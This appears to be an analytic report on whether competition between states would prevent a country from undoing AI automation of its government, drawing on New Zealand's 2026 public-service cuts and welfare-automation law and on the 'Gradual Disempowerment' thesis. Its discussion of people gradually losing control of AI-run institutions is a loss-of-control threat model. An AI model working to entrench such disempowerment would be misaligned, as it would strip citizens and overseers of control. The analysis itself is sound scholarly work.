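# Interstate competition as a limit on reversing AI automation of government

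## What a reversal would involve and how rivals could make it costly

In May 2026 New Zealand's government announced that it would cut 8,700 public service jobs and use more artificial intelligence to help do the work. Ten days later Parliament passed a law that lets the welfare ministry automate benefit decisions. By October an opposition party was promising to undo the cuts, and in November the governing coalition lost its majority.

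If voters turn against a government that AI systems largely run, can the state put human officials back in charge, or would it lose too much to competing states? Countries compete for investment, firms, skilled workers and military strength. A country that returns to slower or more expensive administration while its neighbours stay automated might lose some of each, or it might only have to pay extra wages. No state has yet fully automated its administration and then reversed course, so any answer has to come from partly similar cases.

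### New Zealand in 2026

On 19 May, New Zealand's Finance Minister Nicola Willis and Public Service Minister Paul Goldsmith announced a plan for fewer departments, more use of AI and other digital tools, and savings of NZ$2.4 billion over four years (National Party, *Public service to be overhauled*, 2026). Core staff would fall to about 55,000 by the middle of 2029, roughly 1% of the population. That is 8,700 fewer than in December 2025, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026). The target excludes teachers, health workers, police and defence personnel. Willis explicitly tied the cuts to AI, calling the government's back office "an eighties relic" and presenting AI as the way to get better value for money (1News, *Thousands of public service jobs to go, major Govt shake-up announced*, 2026).

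Officials were less sure, according to *How to cut public sector jobs?* (2026), for which the public broadcaster RNZ reviewed 16 internal documents. In April officials were working towards 60,000 staff when Goldsmith told them to start from 55,000. They replied that this could worsen the risks to performance, and suggested taking until 2031. Sir Brian Roche, the Public Service Commissioner, nonetheless backed the 2029 date and wanted the cut treated as a minimum, so that the state would capture the full value of AI. RNZ found little detailed modelling of the savings or of what the extra AI would cost. *NZ public service chiefs told to model 15% staff cuts* (Tilo, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Post, reports that officials also warned in Cabinet papers that gains from AI could be slow to arrive. In the same papers, officials estimated that more than 11,000 existing posts were at risk,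 because the government had meanwhile funded some 2,400 new ones.

The welfare law moved faster. Parliament passed the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill under urgency on 29 May (1News, *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions*, 2026), and it received royal assent on 4 June (New Zealand Parliament, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, 2026). The Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) defines an automated decision as one with "no substantial human involvement". Before the Act, the ministry could automate decisions only in targeted ways. It can now approve an automated system to make any decision, or exercise any power, under the provisions that the law specifies.

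The uses the Ministry of Social Development described are narrower than the power allows. Software continues a benefit at the current rate when the client confirms the details on file, and suspends it when the client does not answer a review in time. Work and Income, the ministry's benefits service, describes these decisions in *Modernising our processes* as rules-based, with no discretion and no generative AI (the kind behind ChatGPT), and promises that a person will carry out every review a client asks for. The ministry acknowledged that the Privacy Commissioner's office remained concerned about the breadth of the power.

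New Zealand took two separate steps in one month, neither of which makes it an AI-run state. It planned for fewer staff, expecting AI to fill part of the gap, and it gave ordinary rule-following software broad legal scope in welfare.

Public resistance still came quickly. The Greens condemned the bill on the day it passed, and Menéndez March (2026), in *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival*, called it a deliberate choice to make help harder to get. Allen, Boston and Macaulay (2026), three academics at Victoria University of Wellington, doubted in *The push for a smaller public service* that fewer jobs and more AI would give taxpayers better value. Nearly 10,000 public sector workers stopped work for several hours on 9 September, according to Jucan (2026), in *Țara care a anunțat că mii de funcționari publici vor fi înlocuiți*.

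The Public Service Association, the country's largest union, supplied much of the campaign's material, and its claims need some care. PSA's *Poll* (2026) reports that 53% of New Zealanders reject the plan to use AI to replace the work of some staff. The union paid for the poll and published it on the day it launched a campaign to unseat the government. In a statement welcoming the Greens' promise, PSA (2026) also blamed job cuts at the welfare ministry for 6,270 pensioners missing winter energy payments and 14,450 people having their benefits wrongly reduced. The figures and the link to the cuts both come from the union.

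The Greens had promised on 15 October to reverse all $2.4 billion of the cuts, as interest.co.nz reported in *Greens promise reversal of government's $2.4b public service cuts*. Labour, the larger opposition party, was vaguer. Its August fiscal strategy described strong public services as an investment, and the PSA union responded by asking for a clear commitment to reverse the cuts (*Labour urged to commit to rolling back public service cuts*, 2026).

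The election of 7 November did not settle the matter. Preliminary results gave the coalition of National, ACT and New Zealand First a narrow majority, but the Electoral Commission's final count left it with 65 of 130 seats, as NEWS WIRE's *Final New Zealand election count leaves the coalition one seat short* (2026) reported on 27 November. Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori cannot govern either, even with the centrist Opportunity Party, according to Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026). During the campaign Christopher Luxon, now caretaker prime minister, ruled out working with Opportunity, but he has since opened formal talks with it. Opportunity's leader has not ruled out a second election, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026). By 1 December even the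 Greens had "opened the door to National", as Chapman (2026) wrote in *Untangling the spider’s web of coalition negotiations*. Labour has since held Wairarapa and Hamilton East on recounts. A National win in Hamilton East would have let the old coalition govern without Opportunity, as The Straits Times' *New Zealand's Labour wins second recount in setback for National* (2026) noted on 6 December.

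So nobody has won a mandate for reversal, and preparations for the cuts have continued. Before the vote, the Public Service Commission asked department heads to model a 15% reduction for whichever government took office. Four days after the vote, it proposed shrinking the agency that leads the public sector's use of digital technology from 158 permanent roles to 113, and changing its job from building services to giving advice. These numbers come from the union, according to NEWS WIRE's *Public Service Commission plans to cut nearly a third of New Zealand* (2026).

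### What going back would cost

Automated administration means government work in which AI systems, not officials, make the decisions or effectively settle them, as when an official signs whatever the system recommends. By this definition, New Zealand's welfare software is a borderline case because people wrote the rules it applies, and the staffing plan is more a forecast of automation than an example of it.

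In a reversal, a government returns automated work to human officials after a public backlash. The Greens' version would be easy because it would mostly cancel cuts that have not happened. At the end of June the core public service still had 63,912 full-time posts, close to its December level. According to New Zealand Treasury's *Public service transformation* (2026), $2 billion of the planned savings comes from future cuts to agencies' budgets and only $424 million from savings in this year's budgets. Keeping the same promise in 2030, with the officials gone and the systems in place, would be a much larger undertaking.

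The welfare ministry's own rules already allow small reversals. If staff cannot remove or sufficiently reduce an unintended bias in an automated process, the ministry's standard requires them to restore substantial human involvement, and the decision then no longer counts as automated. This works only while the ministry still has people to involve. The promise of review by a person has the same limit. Written into law, it would be a human-decision requirement (a legal rule that a person must make a decision or be able to review and overturn it), and meeting it would take staff who still know how to decide a case.

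This creates the transition cost, which is the one-off cost of rehiring, retraining and rebuilding lost skills. It probably rises with every year of automation, as experienced people retire or find other work. The skills at stake include technical ones, so the proposed cuts to the digital agency are relevant. Officials had also warned ministers that many back-office jobs indirectly support front-line services. A government short of staff can pay for outside help, but this can be expensive. In 2018 Labour revoked a cap on public sector jobs, arguing that it had pushed up spending on contractors, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. This is a small New Zealand precedent for a reversal, though it lifted a limit on hiring and involved no AI systems.

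The running-cost gap is the extra yearly cost, in money or delay, of human over automated administration. The $2.4 billion does not measure this gap because it also covers department mergers, simpler processes and posts left unfilled. The welfare law is more informative. The Ministry of Social Development expected only one of the bill's policies to save money, about $20.5 million net over five years, and that policy changes how the ministry treats a beneficiary's child who turns 18. The ministry expected automation to reduce front-line staff's work and improve efficiency and accuracy, but it gave no separate figure for those gains in its disclosure statement.

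Estimates for the wider digital programme are even less certain. In the Public Service Commission's *Information request regarding advice and modelling underpinning estimated digital cost savings* (2026), officials describe their model as "indicative only". The consultancy PwC built it to test scenarios for merging government computer systems, partly using a 2024 survey that not every agency answered. Officials later adjusted the model. A government planning a reversal would have trouble estimating what it would lose. Controlled trials of AI in public offices are a better guide than such forecasts.

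Rivalry loss is what a state loses because other states stay automated while it does not, over and above the running-cost gap. It helps to imagine that every state went back to human officials on the same day. Each would still pay its transition cost and its running-cost gap, and the rivalry loss would be zero. Over *n* years a reversal costs roughly

*T* + *n*(*g* + *r*)

where *T* is the transition cost, *g* the yearly running-cost gap and *r* the yearly rivalry loss. Voters can decide to pay *T* and *g* much as they decide to pay for smaller school classes. What *r* comes to depends on decisions that foreigners make, and it may grow as rivals' systems improve. A reversal that looks affordable in its first year could look different in its tenth.

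### How other states could make it costlier

Money and firms could leave a country that reversed automation. A company that waits longer for a permit or a customs clearance may build its next plant elsewhere, and a skilled worker may follow. How strong this pressure is depends on capital mobility, the ease with which money and firms can leave a country. Investors can also react without moving any factory. If they expect a government to borrow more to pay its new officials, they can sell its currency or bonds, or demand higher interest, which is called market discipline. It would be hard to tell whether they were reacting to the reversal or to the borrowing. A government that raised taxes to pay its officials might see no such reaction, and one that kept its AI systems but borrowed heavily for another purpose might see the same one.

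Growth could also fall behind that of rivals without a dramatic exit of capital. Slow government decisions delay building and trade, and small differences in growth compound. For illustration, an economy that grows by 1.8% a year instead of 2% is nearly 4% smaller after twenty years. Nobody has estimated the actual effect of a reversal. Much of the loss would occur even if the country had no rivals, so that part belongs to the running-cost gap. It becomes a rivalry loss when being smaller than other economies itself does harm, for instance when exporters lose customers to faster-growing competitors. Growth data are seldom enough to separate the two kinds of loss.

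The remaining route is military and security capacity. A state that returned its intelligence analysis, procurement or logistics to human speed could be weaker than an automated opponent, and might discover this only in a crisis. New Zealand's plan shows how a government can partly avoid the problem, since its staff target excludes police and defence personnel. A state could return welfare and tax cases to officials and leave defence automated. But New Zealand's budget still links civilian staffing to defence, because ministers promised to move some of the savings to the defence force and the police. A government that cancelled the cuts would have to find that money elsewhere or do without it.

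It may also be that nobody punishes the reversal. Few firms choose a country for how it reviews disability benefits, and a foreign government gains nothing obvious when another state's pension office is slow. The country would then pay the transition cost once and the extra running costs every year, and people would argue about whether that was worthwhile as they do about other questions of taxes and services. New Zealand's debate has so far looked much like this. In their May statement, the ministers compared the public service with the country's own businesses and households, which already use AI, and did not mention rival states.

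The Public Service Commission's *Briefings to the Incoming Minister for Public Service and Digitising Government* (2026) criticised slow uptake of new technology, especially AI, and pointed to Singapore as a comparable country with better digital services. Choosing to copy another state's institutions without having lost to it is called emulation. It can discourage a reversal before any rival has done any harm, because officials and ministers do not want to be the ones who fell behind.

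### What the evidence can show

All the evidence on how rivals would respond is indirect. New Zealand's experience shows how a backlash forms, but it provides no evidence yet on foreign punishment because no government there has carried out a reversal. Theorists of competition between states can work out the conditions under which rivals would punish a reversal, but not how often those conditions hold. The long historical record of which states survived and which copied their neighbours does bear on how often they hold, but none of the older states in it ran on AI.

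Investors can quickly push a government to change course, as they did in France from 1981 to 1983, Greece in 2015 and Britain in 2022. But those disputes were over economic policy and public money, and a reversal of AI automation would resemble them only to the extent that it cost enough to alarm lenders.

Comparisons between countries with fast and slow digital services come closer to everyday administration, but a country that reversed automation would lack the experienced clerks that a country which never automated still has. Trials of AI in public offices measure the running-cost gap most directly. They don't measure rivalry loss, because they compare people with and without the tools inside a single government. Laws and treaties that keep a person in the decision test whether a large market, or a group of states acting together, can keep a more expensive rule while others do without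 it. Most of those rules date from a time when leaving the decision to a machine saved much less than it may soon save.

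## The theoretical argument that competition forces states to stay automated

Some researchers expect competition between states to keep governments automated. In their view, a country could vote to put officials back in charge, but it would then fall behind automated states until it changed its mind or lost the power to choose. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed version of the argument. It describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system trying to seize power. In this account, machines become more competitive than people in one role after another, and institutions that no longer need people gradually stop serving them.

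They write about states that hold back from automating, and a reversal is a slightly different case. Carried over to it, their argument has four steps:

1. AI systems do the work of government better or more cheaply than officials do.
2. A state that keeps people in that work therefore loses power relative to states that do not.
3. The loss is big enough to make the state change its policy, or to let rivals displace it.
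4. So when one country alone returns to human administration, the return does not last.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that officials keep office hours and can take in only so much information, while an AI system can analyse data without a break, put a new regulation into effect almost at once and apply it more consistently. They accept that installing such systems may be expensive, but expect savings later.

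Kulveit and colleagues argue that geopolitical competition would push governments to adopt AI early, because of the benefits of moving first in military technology, economic planning and diplomacy. Countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation might be at a significant disadvantage against countries that give more of this work to AI. Kulveit and colleagues say less about how a loss of relative power would change policy, but they do write that those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will "eventually be displaced by those who do not". This is a claim about competitive selection, in which states with less effective institutions disappear, weaken or end up copying others. It covers companies as well as governments, and it fits companies better, because a company that can't match its competitors' prices runs out of money, while a government with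 slow tax offices still has its territory and its power to tax.

In their discussion of remedies, Kulveit and colleagues claim that one country can't hold out alone. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, or tax AI revenues and use the money to subsidise human work. But the more of AI's potential value these measures give up, the stronger the incentive to get around them. The measures also work much less well if only some countries adopt them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies could then be in the states whose people have the least power. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as "stopgaps", though they think these could buy time for sturdier solutions.

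Reversing automation would be harder than holding back from it, because a state that has already automated must also manage the transition back to human staff. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that would make that transition harder, which they call anticipatory disinvestment. Once people expect machines to take over a task, they stop learning it and employers stop training for it. They make the point about the economy in general, but it also applies to tax inspectors and benefits officers. The supply of trained people could shrink years before a government dismissed anyone.

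Only part of the pressure they describe comes from abroad. A state with no rivals would still want cheaper administration, and its leaders might also like the control. As long as the government controls them, AI systems don't take bribes, build their own power bases or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI firms and relies on automated policing would also have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that depend on oil money. A failed reversal is therefore not necessarily evidence of foreign pressure, because leaders may simply have preferred to keep the AI systems. They might still blame foreign competition, since that reason is easier to defend in public.

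### Where the idea comes from

In a 2015 article, the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended a form of technological determinism that he called military–economic adaptationism. It holds that economic and military competition keeps societies on a narrow set of paths, because societies that organise themselves well around a powerful technology outdo those that don't, whatever their members would have preferred.

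In Dafoe's theory, how much choice states have depends on the scale at which one looks. A ministry or a country may turn down a technology for years, and the people involved are making real choices. Across many countries and a long period, choices that make states much less competitive tend to die out. In Kulveit and colleagues' summary, everyone is free locally to make uncompetitive choices for a time, while competition still constrains the larger outcome. The theory therefore allows for a reversal of automation, but implies that one that made the state much less competitive would stay local or temporary. It is too general to predict how long a temporary reversal would last, and voters would reasonably want to know whether to expect five years or eighty.

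Dafoe developed the idea with Morgan MacInnes and Ben Garfinkel in *Anarchy as Architect*, which appeared in International Studies Quarterly (2024). Anarchy here means a world with no government above the states. Their model ranks every possible way of organising a society on two scales, how well people live in it and how well it competes with other societies. A new technology adds possibilities, but states can't choose freely among them, because only the arrangements that compete well enough survive. People end up better off if the most competitive new arrangement is also good to live in, but if it is bad to live in, they can end up worse off even though the same technology has made better lives possible. Kulveit and colleagues quote the paper's conclusion that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

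One example is the shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze made very good weapons but was scarce, so rulers could equip only a small elite, who fought from chariots and held most of the power. Iron was common enough to arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry then replaced the chariot elite, power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. These changes did not depend on anyone deciding how equal society should be.

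In the model, whether a state can reverse automation depends on how far its competitiveness exceeds the minimum needed to survive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country scores 90 for competitiveness with automated offices and 88 with human ones. If survival requires a score of 60, the country can return to human officials and lose only two points. If rivals improve until survival requires 89, it can't survive with human officials. The bronze and iron cases suggest that such a threshold has mattered in war, but they don't show where it lies for a rich modern state, or how many points a state would lose by returning a benefits office to human staff.

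### A fixed cost and a growing one

The argument depends heavily on whether human administration makes a country poorer by a fixed amount or makes it grow more slowly. The following example uses illustrative numbers.

Two countries start with economies of the same size and would otherwise grow at the same rate, but one of them brings back its human officials. If this costs a fixed 0.2% of GDP every year, that country is 0.2% poorer than the other in the first year and still 0.2% poorer after twenty, when it has spent a total of about 4% of one year's income.

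If human administration instead lowers the growth rate, the distance widens every year. With a growth gap of *d* a year, the country's economy after *t* years is

*e*^(−*dt*)

times the size of its twin's. A gap of half a percentage point means *d* = 0.005, which leaves the country about 10% smaller after 20 years. With a gap of 5 points it is about 63% smaller.

| Effect of human administration (illustrative) | Shortfall after 20 years | Time until the economy is half its twin's size |
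|---|---|---|
| Costs 0.2% of GDP every year | 0.2% | never |
| Lowers growth by 0.5 points a year | about 10% | about 139 years |
| Lowers growth by 5 points a year | about 63% | about 14 years |

The fixed cost is the gap in running costs. Even the half-point growth gap does more damage than this after about five months. Over twenty years, that growth gap would leave the country about 10% behind and cause real trouble, with lower wages than its neighbours and perhaps some emigration, but a country can fall that far behind and keep its institutions. The prediction that rivals will displace such a state only starts to look right near the bottom row, where the country would have half its twin's tax base within 14 years.

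Kulveit and colleagues cite a historical parallel from an essay by Beren Millidge. England's landed aristocracy was very strong when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Landowners could lose power even while keeping everything they owned, because other people's wealth was growing faster.

The other way a state can suffer a large loss is through military weakness, which can lose it a war even without a growth gap. Even a small fixed cost could matter, depending on how the state pays it. For a country that spends 2% of GDP on defence, 0.2% of GDP is a tenth of the defence budget. The reversal would weaken the armed forces if ministers took the officials' wages from that budget, but not if they raised taxes a little to cover them.

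Unless automating government increases economic growth or military strength, the argument shows only that human administration costs more, which most supporters of a reversal would probably admit.

### Could human administration slow growth?

Much of what a welfare office does has no obvious effect on the growth rate. It moves money from taxpayers to claimants, and a late decision is hard on the claimant but doesn't delay new inventions. Offices that approve things have a more obvious effect on growth, because other people's investments have to wait for their decisions.

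A delay in government decisions does more economic harm when growth is faster. Suppose human officials take six months longer than an AI system to approve each new factory, and the only effect is to put their country six months behind an otherwise identical country that uses AI. At 2% annual growth, its economy would be permanently about 1% smaller than the other country's. If AI raised growth in both countries to 20% a year, the same delay would leave it about 9% smaller.

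Delays do more harm when each round of investment has to finish before the next can start. In another invented example, a round takes two years and raises output by 10%, so the economy grows by about 4.8% a year. If an ordinary queue adds six months to every round, growth falls to about 3.8% a year. After 20 years, the country's economy is roughly 17% smaller than that of an otherwise identical country without the queue.

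Slow offices might also lose business altogether. Kulveit and colleagues discuss a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who worry that automated companies will come to prefer dealing with other fully automated companies because the deals close faster. A customs service that works at human speed could lose business in the same way if shipping companies sent their goods through automated ports.

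The effect would probably be milder, for several reasons. A reversal concerns the government's own work, so companies would keep their AI systems and most of the growth that came with them. A government could also hire more people to clear the queue. It would pay more in wages, but much of the delay would disappear, and the burden would be a fixed cost again rather than slower growth. Or it could abolish some of the approvals. None of this would help with work that has to happen in seconds, such as stopping a cyberattack, but planning permission does not have to be granted that quickly. The slowness of human officials today is also weak evidence of how slow a well-staffed office has to be.

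A 2019 study by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, cited in von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), found that GDP per capita rises by about 20% after a country becomes a democracy. If that rise took 25 years, growth would be about 0.7 percentage points a year faster during that time, and the extra growth would then stop. So a very large institutional change may produce an effect of roughly the size in the middle row of the table, and only for a while. Reversing automation would leave the constitution alone and change who makes decisions in government offices. That seems a much smaller change, though a comparison with the past may mislead if AI comes to do most of a government's work.

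The evidence on innovation is weaker. Von Knebel cites one study of 132 countries over 37 years that found autocracies were generally less innovative, and two others that found no such link. If researchers can't agree on whether a whole form of government affects innovation, there is little basis for a confident estimate of how much innovation depends on whether officials or AI systems sign planning permits.

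Von Knebel is more pessimistic, concluding that advanced AI could take away the economic, military and decision-making advantages that democracies have had over dictatorships. Armies would need fewer willing soldiers, employers would need fewer educated workers, and autocrats could process information much better. The least scrupulous autocrats might gain most, because they would deploy AI most carelessly. Von Knebel bases this on a review of existing studies and forecasts and does not estimate the size of the effect. If the conclusion is right, the countries where voters can force a reversal would already be losing ground and would find an expensive reversal harder to afford.

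### What critics dispute

Whether AI governs better depends on what governing well means. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that a state needs systems that people can govern and institutions able to oversee them, as well as technical capacity. Otherwise, systems that no accountable institution can check or correct will make decisions about people's jobs, housing, health care and legal rights. On this view, legitimacy is part of what makes a state able to govern, so an automated state could be faster and still govern worse.

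Kulveit and colleagues would accept much of this. They expect AI-run states to look efficient, with less crime, less petty corruption and higher tax revenue, while citizens find it increasingly hard to understand or challenge what the state does. But they think competition rewards the efficiency. Rivals have no reason to care about a country's legitimacy unless legitimacy affects that country's strength. At present it does because, as Kulveit and colleagues note, states depend on people paying their taxes and obeying the law mostly voluntarily. A government that lost this cooperation by automating too much could be weaker than one that kept its officials. Keeping officials would be less of an advantage if revenue came mainly from AI firms and machines did the policing. The legitimacy objection is therefore a good one for the next few years but weaker for the distant future that Kulveit and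 colleagues have in mind.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which its author describes as very rough notes on the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper, raises a different objection. If AI systems really do what people want, giving them control could be a very good outcome, and refusing could be a grave mistake. The notes compare human decision-making in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. This argument supports the prediction that states will stay automated but removes most of the alarm, because voters who reversed automation would be giving up better government, and foreign punishment would be a secondary concern. It would not persuade people who object to being governed by machines even when the decisions are good, and some of any backlash would surely come from them.

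The same notes also question how strong competition between states is, which is more damaging to the argument. They set three opposing forces against the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues list: AI systems that serve people's interests, the formal powers of human leaders, and human wealth. Their author looks for concrete cases in which states would have strong incentives to do something harmful to people, and doesn't find the pressures convincing in the cases that come to mind. Kulveit and colleagues had already written that the incentives should grow as AI systems prove themselves, and that pressure in one part of society spreads to others. For example, companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence governments, as the tobacco industry did for decades. This is a plausible account of the direction of the pressure, but it doesn't estimate the size, and the table above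 shows how much the size matters.

The pressure may also depend on how many strong states there are. *Technological Change and the International System* covers two hundred years of technology adoption and finds that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated among states, apparently because they feared attack or coercion. If the United States and China came to dominate AI, other governments might feel less pressure to keep up than they would in a world of many equally strong states, although a small country next to one of the two could still feel strong pressure.

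Wealth could also reduce the damage. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, people who can no longer earn wages may still own capital and live on the income from it. Similarly, if a state with human administration grew more slowly, its citizens and pension funds could invest in faster-growing economies, so its national income would fall behind by less than its output. This works better for countries that are already rich, and it would do little for military strength, which depends on what a country can produce or buy in a crisis.

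Kulveit and colleagues and their critic agree that coordination between countries would help, but disagree about whether countries could manage it. The critic thinks it would not be too hard, since only a few states and companies lead in AI, they deal with each other repeatedly, and trustworthy AI could help them reach agreements. Kulveit and colleagues stress that the pressures against coordination would keep growing. An agreement among the leaders might also do little for a country like New Zealand. For example, the United States and China could agree to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons but leave Singapore and Australia free to automate their ports and tax offices.

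The notes' author also thinks that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. This is partly true of a reversal. With a half-point growth gap, the country would be only about 2.5% smaller after five years, and it could automate again if voters didn't like the result. With a 5-point gap, it would be 22% smaller by then, and automating again would restore its growth rate but not the lost ground. Growth also varies so much from year to year that a half-point gap might not be visible after five years. Putting off a reversal until the problems are obvious would also raise the transition cost.

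Despite these doubts, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to make the best case for the theory. Its scenario has about 20 leading AI companies and several competing blocs of countries. People who distrust AI use it less and start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Others adopt it and adjust their beliefs until they feel comfortable with what they are doing. This example is about individuals, but voters in a country that had gone back to human officials might change in the same way. They would see richer neighbours with quicker services and start to question the need for human officials. If they then elected a government that automated again, this would have happened without threats from rivals or investors leaving. It would look like emulation, and observers would struggle to say whether competition had forced the outcome.

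## What two centuries of state survival and technology adoption show

If competition harms badly organised states, two centuries of history should include examples. The harshest outcome is elimination, in which a stronger state conquers or absorbs a weaker one. Emulation is milder, since a state that copies its rivals keeps its independence. Political scientists have collected data on both. The data can show how strongly competition usually affects states, and which ones, but because people ran all of these states, it can't show how much weaker a state becomes by returning work from AI systems to officials.

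### Which states disappeared

Between 1816 and 1945, a state disappeared from the map every three years on average, according to political scientist Tanisha Fazal's *The Return of Conquest?* (2022). That is about 43 state deaths, at a time when there were roughly a third as many states as today. Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently. Half the countries on an 1816 map no longer exist, according to Fazal's *State Death*, though some joined a larger state without being conquered, as Bavaria did when the German Empire formed in 1871.

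These numbers look like strong selection, but the theory also requires that weaker states were more likely to die. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, tested this with event history analysis, which estimates how characteristics such as a state's power and alliances change its chance of dying at a given time if it has survived until then. Fazal found the relationship between power and survival "tenuous". Location mattered more. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. Each rival fears that the other will take the state in the middle, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone.

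Poland is the best-known example of a state destroyed by its neighbours. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided it among themselves between 1772 and 1795, and it did not regain independence for more than a century. Bad institutions surely contributed, since a single member of the Polish parliament could block legislation and the army was small. But when reformers adopted a stronger constitution in 1791, it alarmed the neighbours before it could make Poland safer. Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 the neighbours had taken the rest of the country.

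Violent state death nearly stopped after 1945. Fazal attributes this largely to a norm against conquest, which the United States helped write into the UN Charter and was strong enough to enforce. Nuclear weapons also made the great powers warier of war, and trade gave countries access to resources they might once have seized. The exceptions include North Vietnam's takeover of South Vietnam in 1975 and, by Fazal's count, the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq, which left borders unchanged. Still, a government that ran its tax office badly in 1990 was much more likely to damage its finances than to lose its independence.

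Altman (2020), in *Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, used new data and found that attempts to conquer part of a state remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. A state weakened militarily by reversing automation might therefore worry more about losing a border region or an island than about its survival.

### Weak states that survive

Fazal studied only recognised states, which leaves out many governments that fought for survival and lost. In *How States Die*, Lemke (2025) adds "territorial contenders", which control land and people without diplomatic recognition, as Somaliland did for decades. Lemke found that strength was unrelated to state death and that winning conflicts did not go with longer survival, even though the added cases include many more deaths, which could have supported the theory.

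The political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, in a review of the book, adds that defeat does raise a state's risk of death. Both findings can be true, because losing a war may destroy a state even if winning one doesn't protect it. Gleditsch also questions Lemke's definition of state death, which includes some cases where a contender replaces a government. Many scholars would call that a change of regime. Lemke's examples include Somalia in 1991, where the state collapsed from within and no foreign power absorbed it.

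Lemke's wider data cast doubt on one of Fazal's results. Lemke (2025), in the chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States*, found that death became less likely after 1945 only for the unrecognised contenders. This is because Lemke studies only the developing world, and the drop among recognised states disappears when developed countries are left out. The post-war record is therefore still reassuring for a rich democracy considering a reversal, but a poor country has less reason to rely on it. Lemke's chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) reports strong support for the earlier finding about buffer states, and also shows that they lose more wars. On this evidence, Mongolia, which lies between Russia and China, has more to fear from any loss of strength than New Zealand does.

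In a 2015 article, J. C. Sharman examined micro-states, which should be the first to disappear if war and competition removed ineffective states. Their number has instead grown greatly since 1945. Nauru has about 12,000 people and no army, uses Australia's currency and relies on Australia for its defence. Liechtenstein abolished its army in 1868 and remains independent. Such countries show that a state can survive without functions that theorists consider essential, provided that somebody else supplies them or nobody exploits their absence.

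The number of states has also risen since its low point in the twentieth century, which counts against a theory that favours the strong. At that low point, according to Cederman, Girardin, Müller-Crepon and colleagues in *Nationalism and the Transformation of the State*, a third of the states that had existed a century earlier remained. For the rest of the century, empires broke up into smaller states, ending with the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia.

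A country could lose a great deal by reversing AI automation of its government without putting its survival at risk. Nauru has kept its independence, but few voters elsewhere would want their country to have as little influence over world affairs.

### Selection through recognition

Hendrik Spruyt's *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994) describes a kind of selection that doesn't depend on conquest. In late medieval Europe, territorial kingdoms such as France competed with Italian city-states and the Hanseatic League, an association of mostly north German trading towns. The League was strong enough to impose terms on Denmark in 1370 after a war, but it had no clear borders and no central authority that could bind all its towns to an agreement. Kings preferred to deal with other rulers who could keep their promises, and they came to treat only such rulers as legitimate partners.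 Italian city-states survived longer because they behaved like sovereign states towards outsiders. Many small German principalities also lasted, although almost any large neighbour could have defeated them.

Spruyt's argument makes the survival of Sharman's micro-states less reassuring. Perhaps they survive because they have recognised sovereignty, the one feature other states insist on, and selection has already removed the political forms that lacked it.

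Automated states might one day refuse to deal with a state that had returned to human administration. They might build customs or tax arrangements that require each side's systems to answer the other's within seconds, which would exclude a country with human offices, much as the League was excluded. No country has yet been excluded in this way for employing too many officials. Recognition today depends on territory, population and a government able to make commitments, and a state that had just brought its officials back would still have all three.

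### Copying under pressure

Emulation is harder to measure than conquest. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Helen Milner and Sondre Ulvund Solstad looked for it in the spread of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, across nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. Using roughly 80,000 observations, each covering one technology in one country in one year, they compared growth in use per person with how concentrated power was among states.

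Their measure starts from each state's share of the world total of six resources: population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. If *s*ᵢ is the average of state *i*'s six shares and *n* is the number of states, concentration is

*C* = √[(Σ*s*ᵢ² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)]

The concentration index equals 0 when all states hold equal resources and 1 when one state holds them all. If one of ten states held 37% of the resources and the others held 7% each, the index would be 0.30, close to the historical average.

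Milner and Solstad estimate that when concentration falls by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, annual growth in the use of a new technology rises from 4.26% to 5.6%. In the ten-state world, the same fall happens when the leader's share drops from about 35% to about 32%. After 20 years at the higher rate, use per person would be about three times its starting level, compared with 2.3 times at the lower rate.

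Milner and Solstad explain the result with a model of a government under pressure from two sides at home. Some groups want a new technology and others want to stop it. Later the government may face a dispute with a foreign state. If one side is much stronger, the weaker one backs down, and if they are close in strength, both escalate. The government chooses the level of support for the technology, *s*, that maximises

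3*V*(*s*; *τ*) + *g*₁(*s*) + *g*₂(*s*)

Here *V* is the expected outcome of foreign disputes, which counts three times because the government and both domestic groups care about it. *g*₁ and *g*₂ are what the technology itself is worth to its opponents and its supporters, respectively. *τ* measures how competitive the world is, and it rises with the chance of a dispute and with how evenly power is spread.

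Voters who resent automated administration would belong among the opponents. They can win when *τ* is low, but their anger may not be enough when it is high. In the model, though, competition has this effect only if more technology makes the state stronger in a dispute. If automating pensions adds nothing to a country's strength, *V* is the same at every level of automation and foreign danger gives no reason to keep the systems. Milner and Solstad found some support for this distinction. When they dropped televisions and cash machines, which they assumed to be of little use against a foreign challenge, the estimated effect of concentration grew by about 20%. Like cash machines, automated benefits systems may well add little to a state's strength against its rivals.

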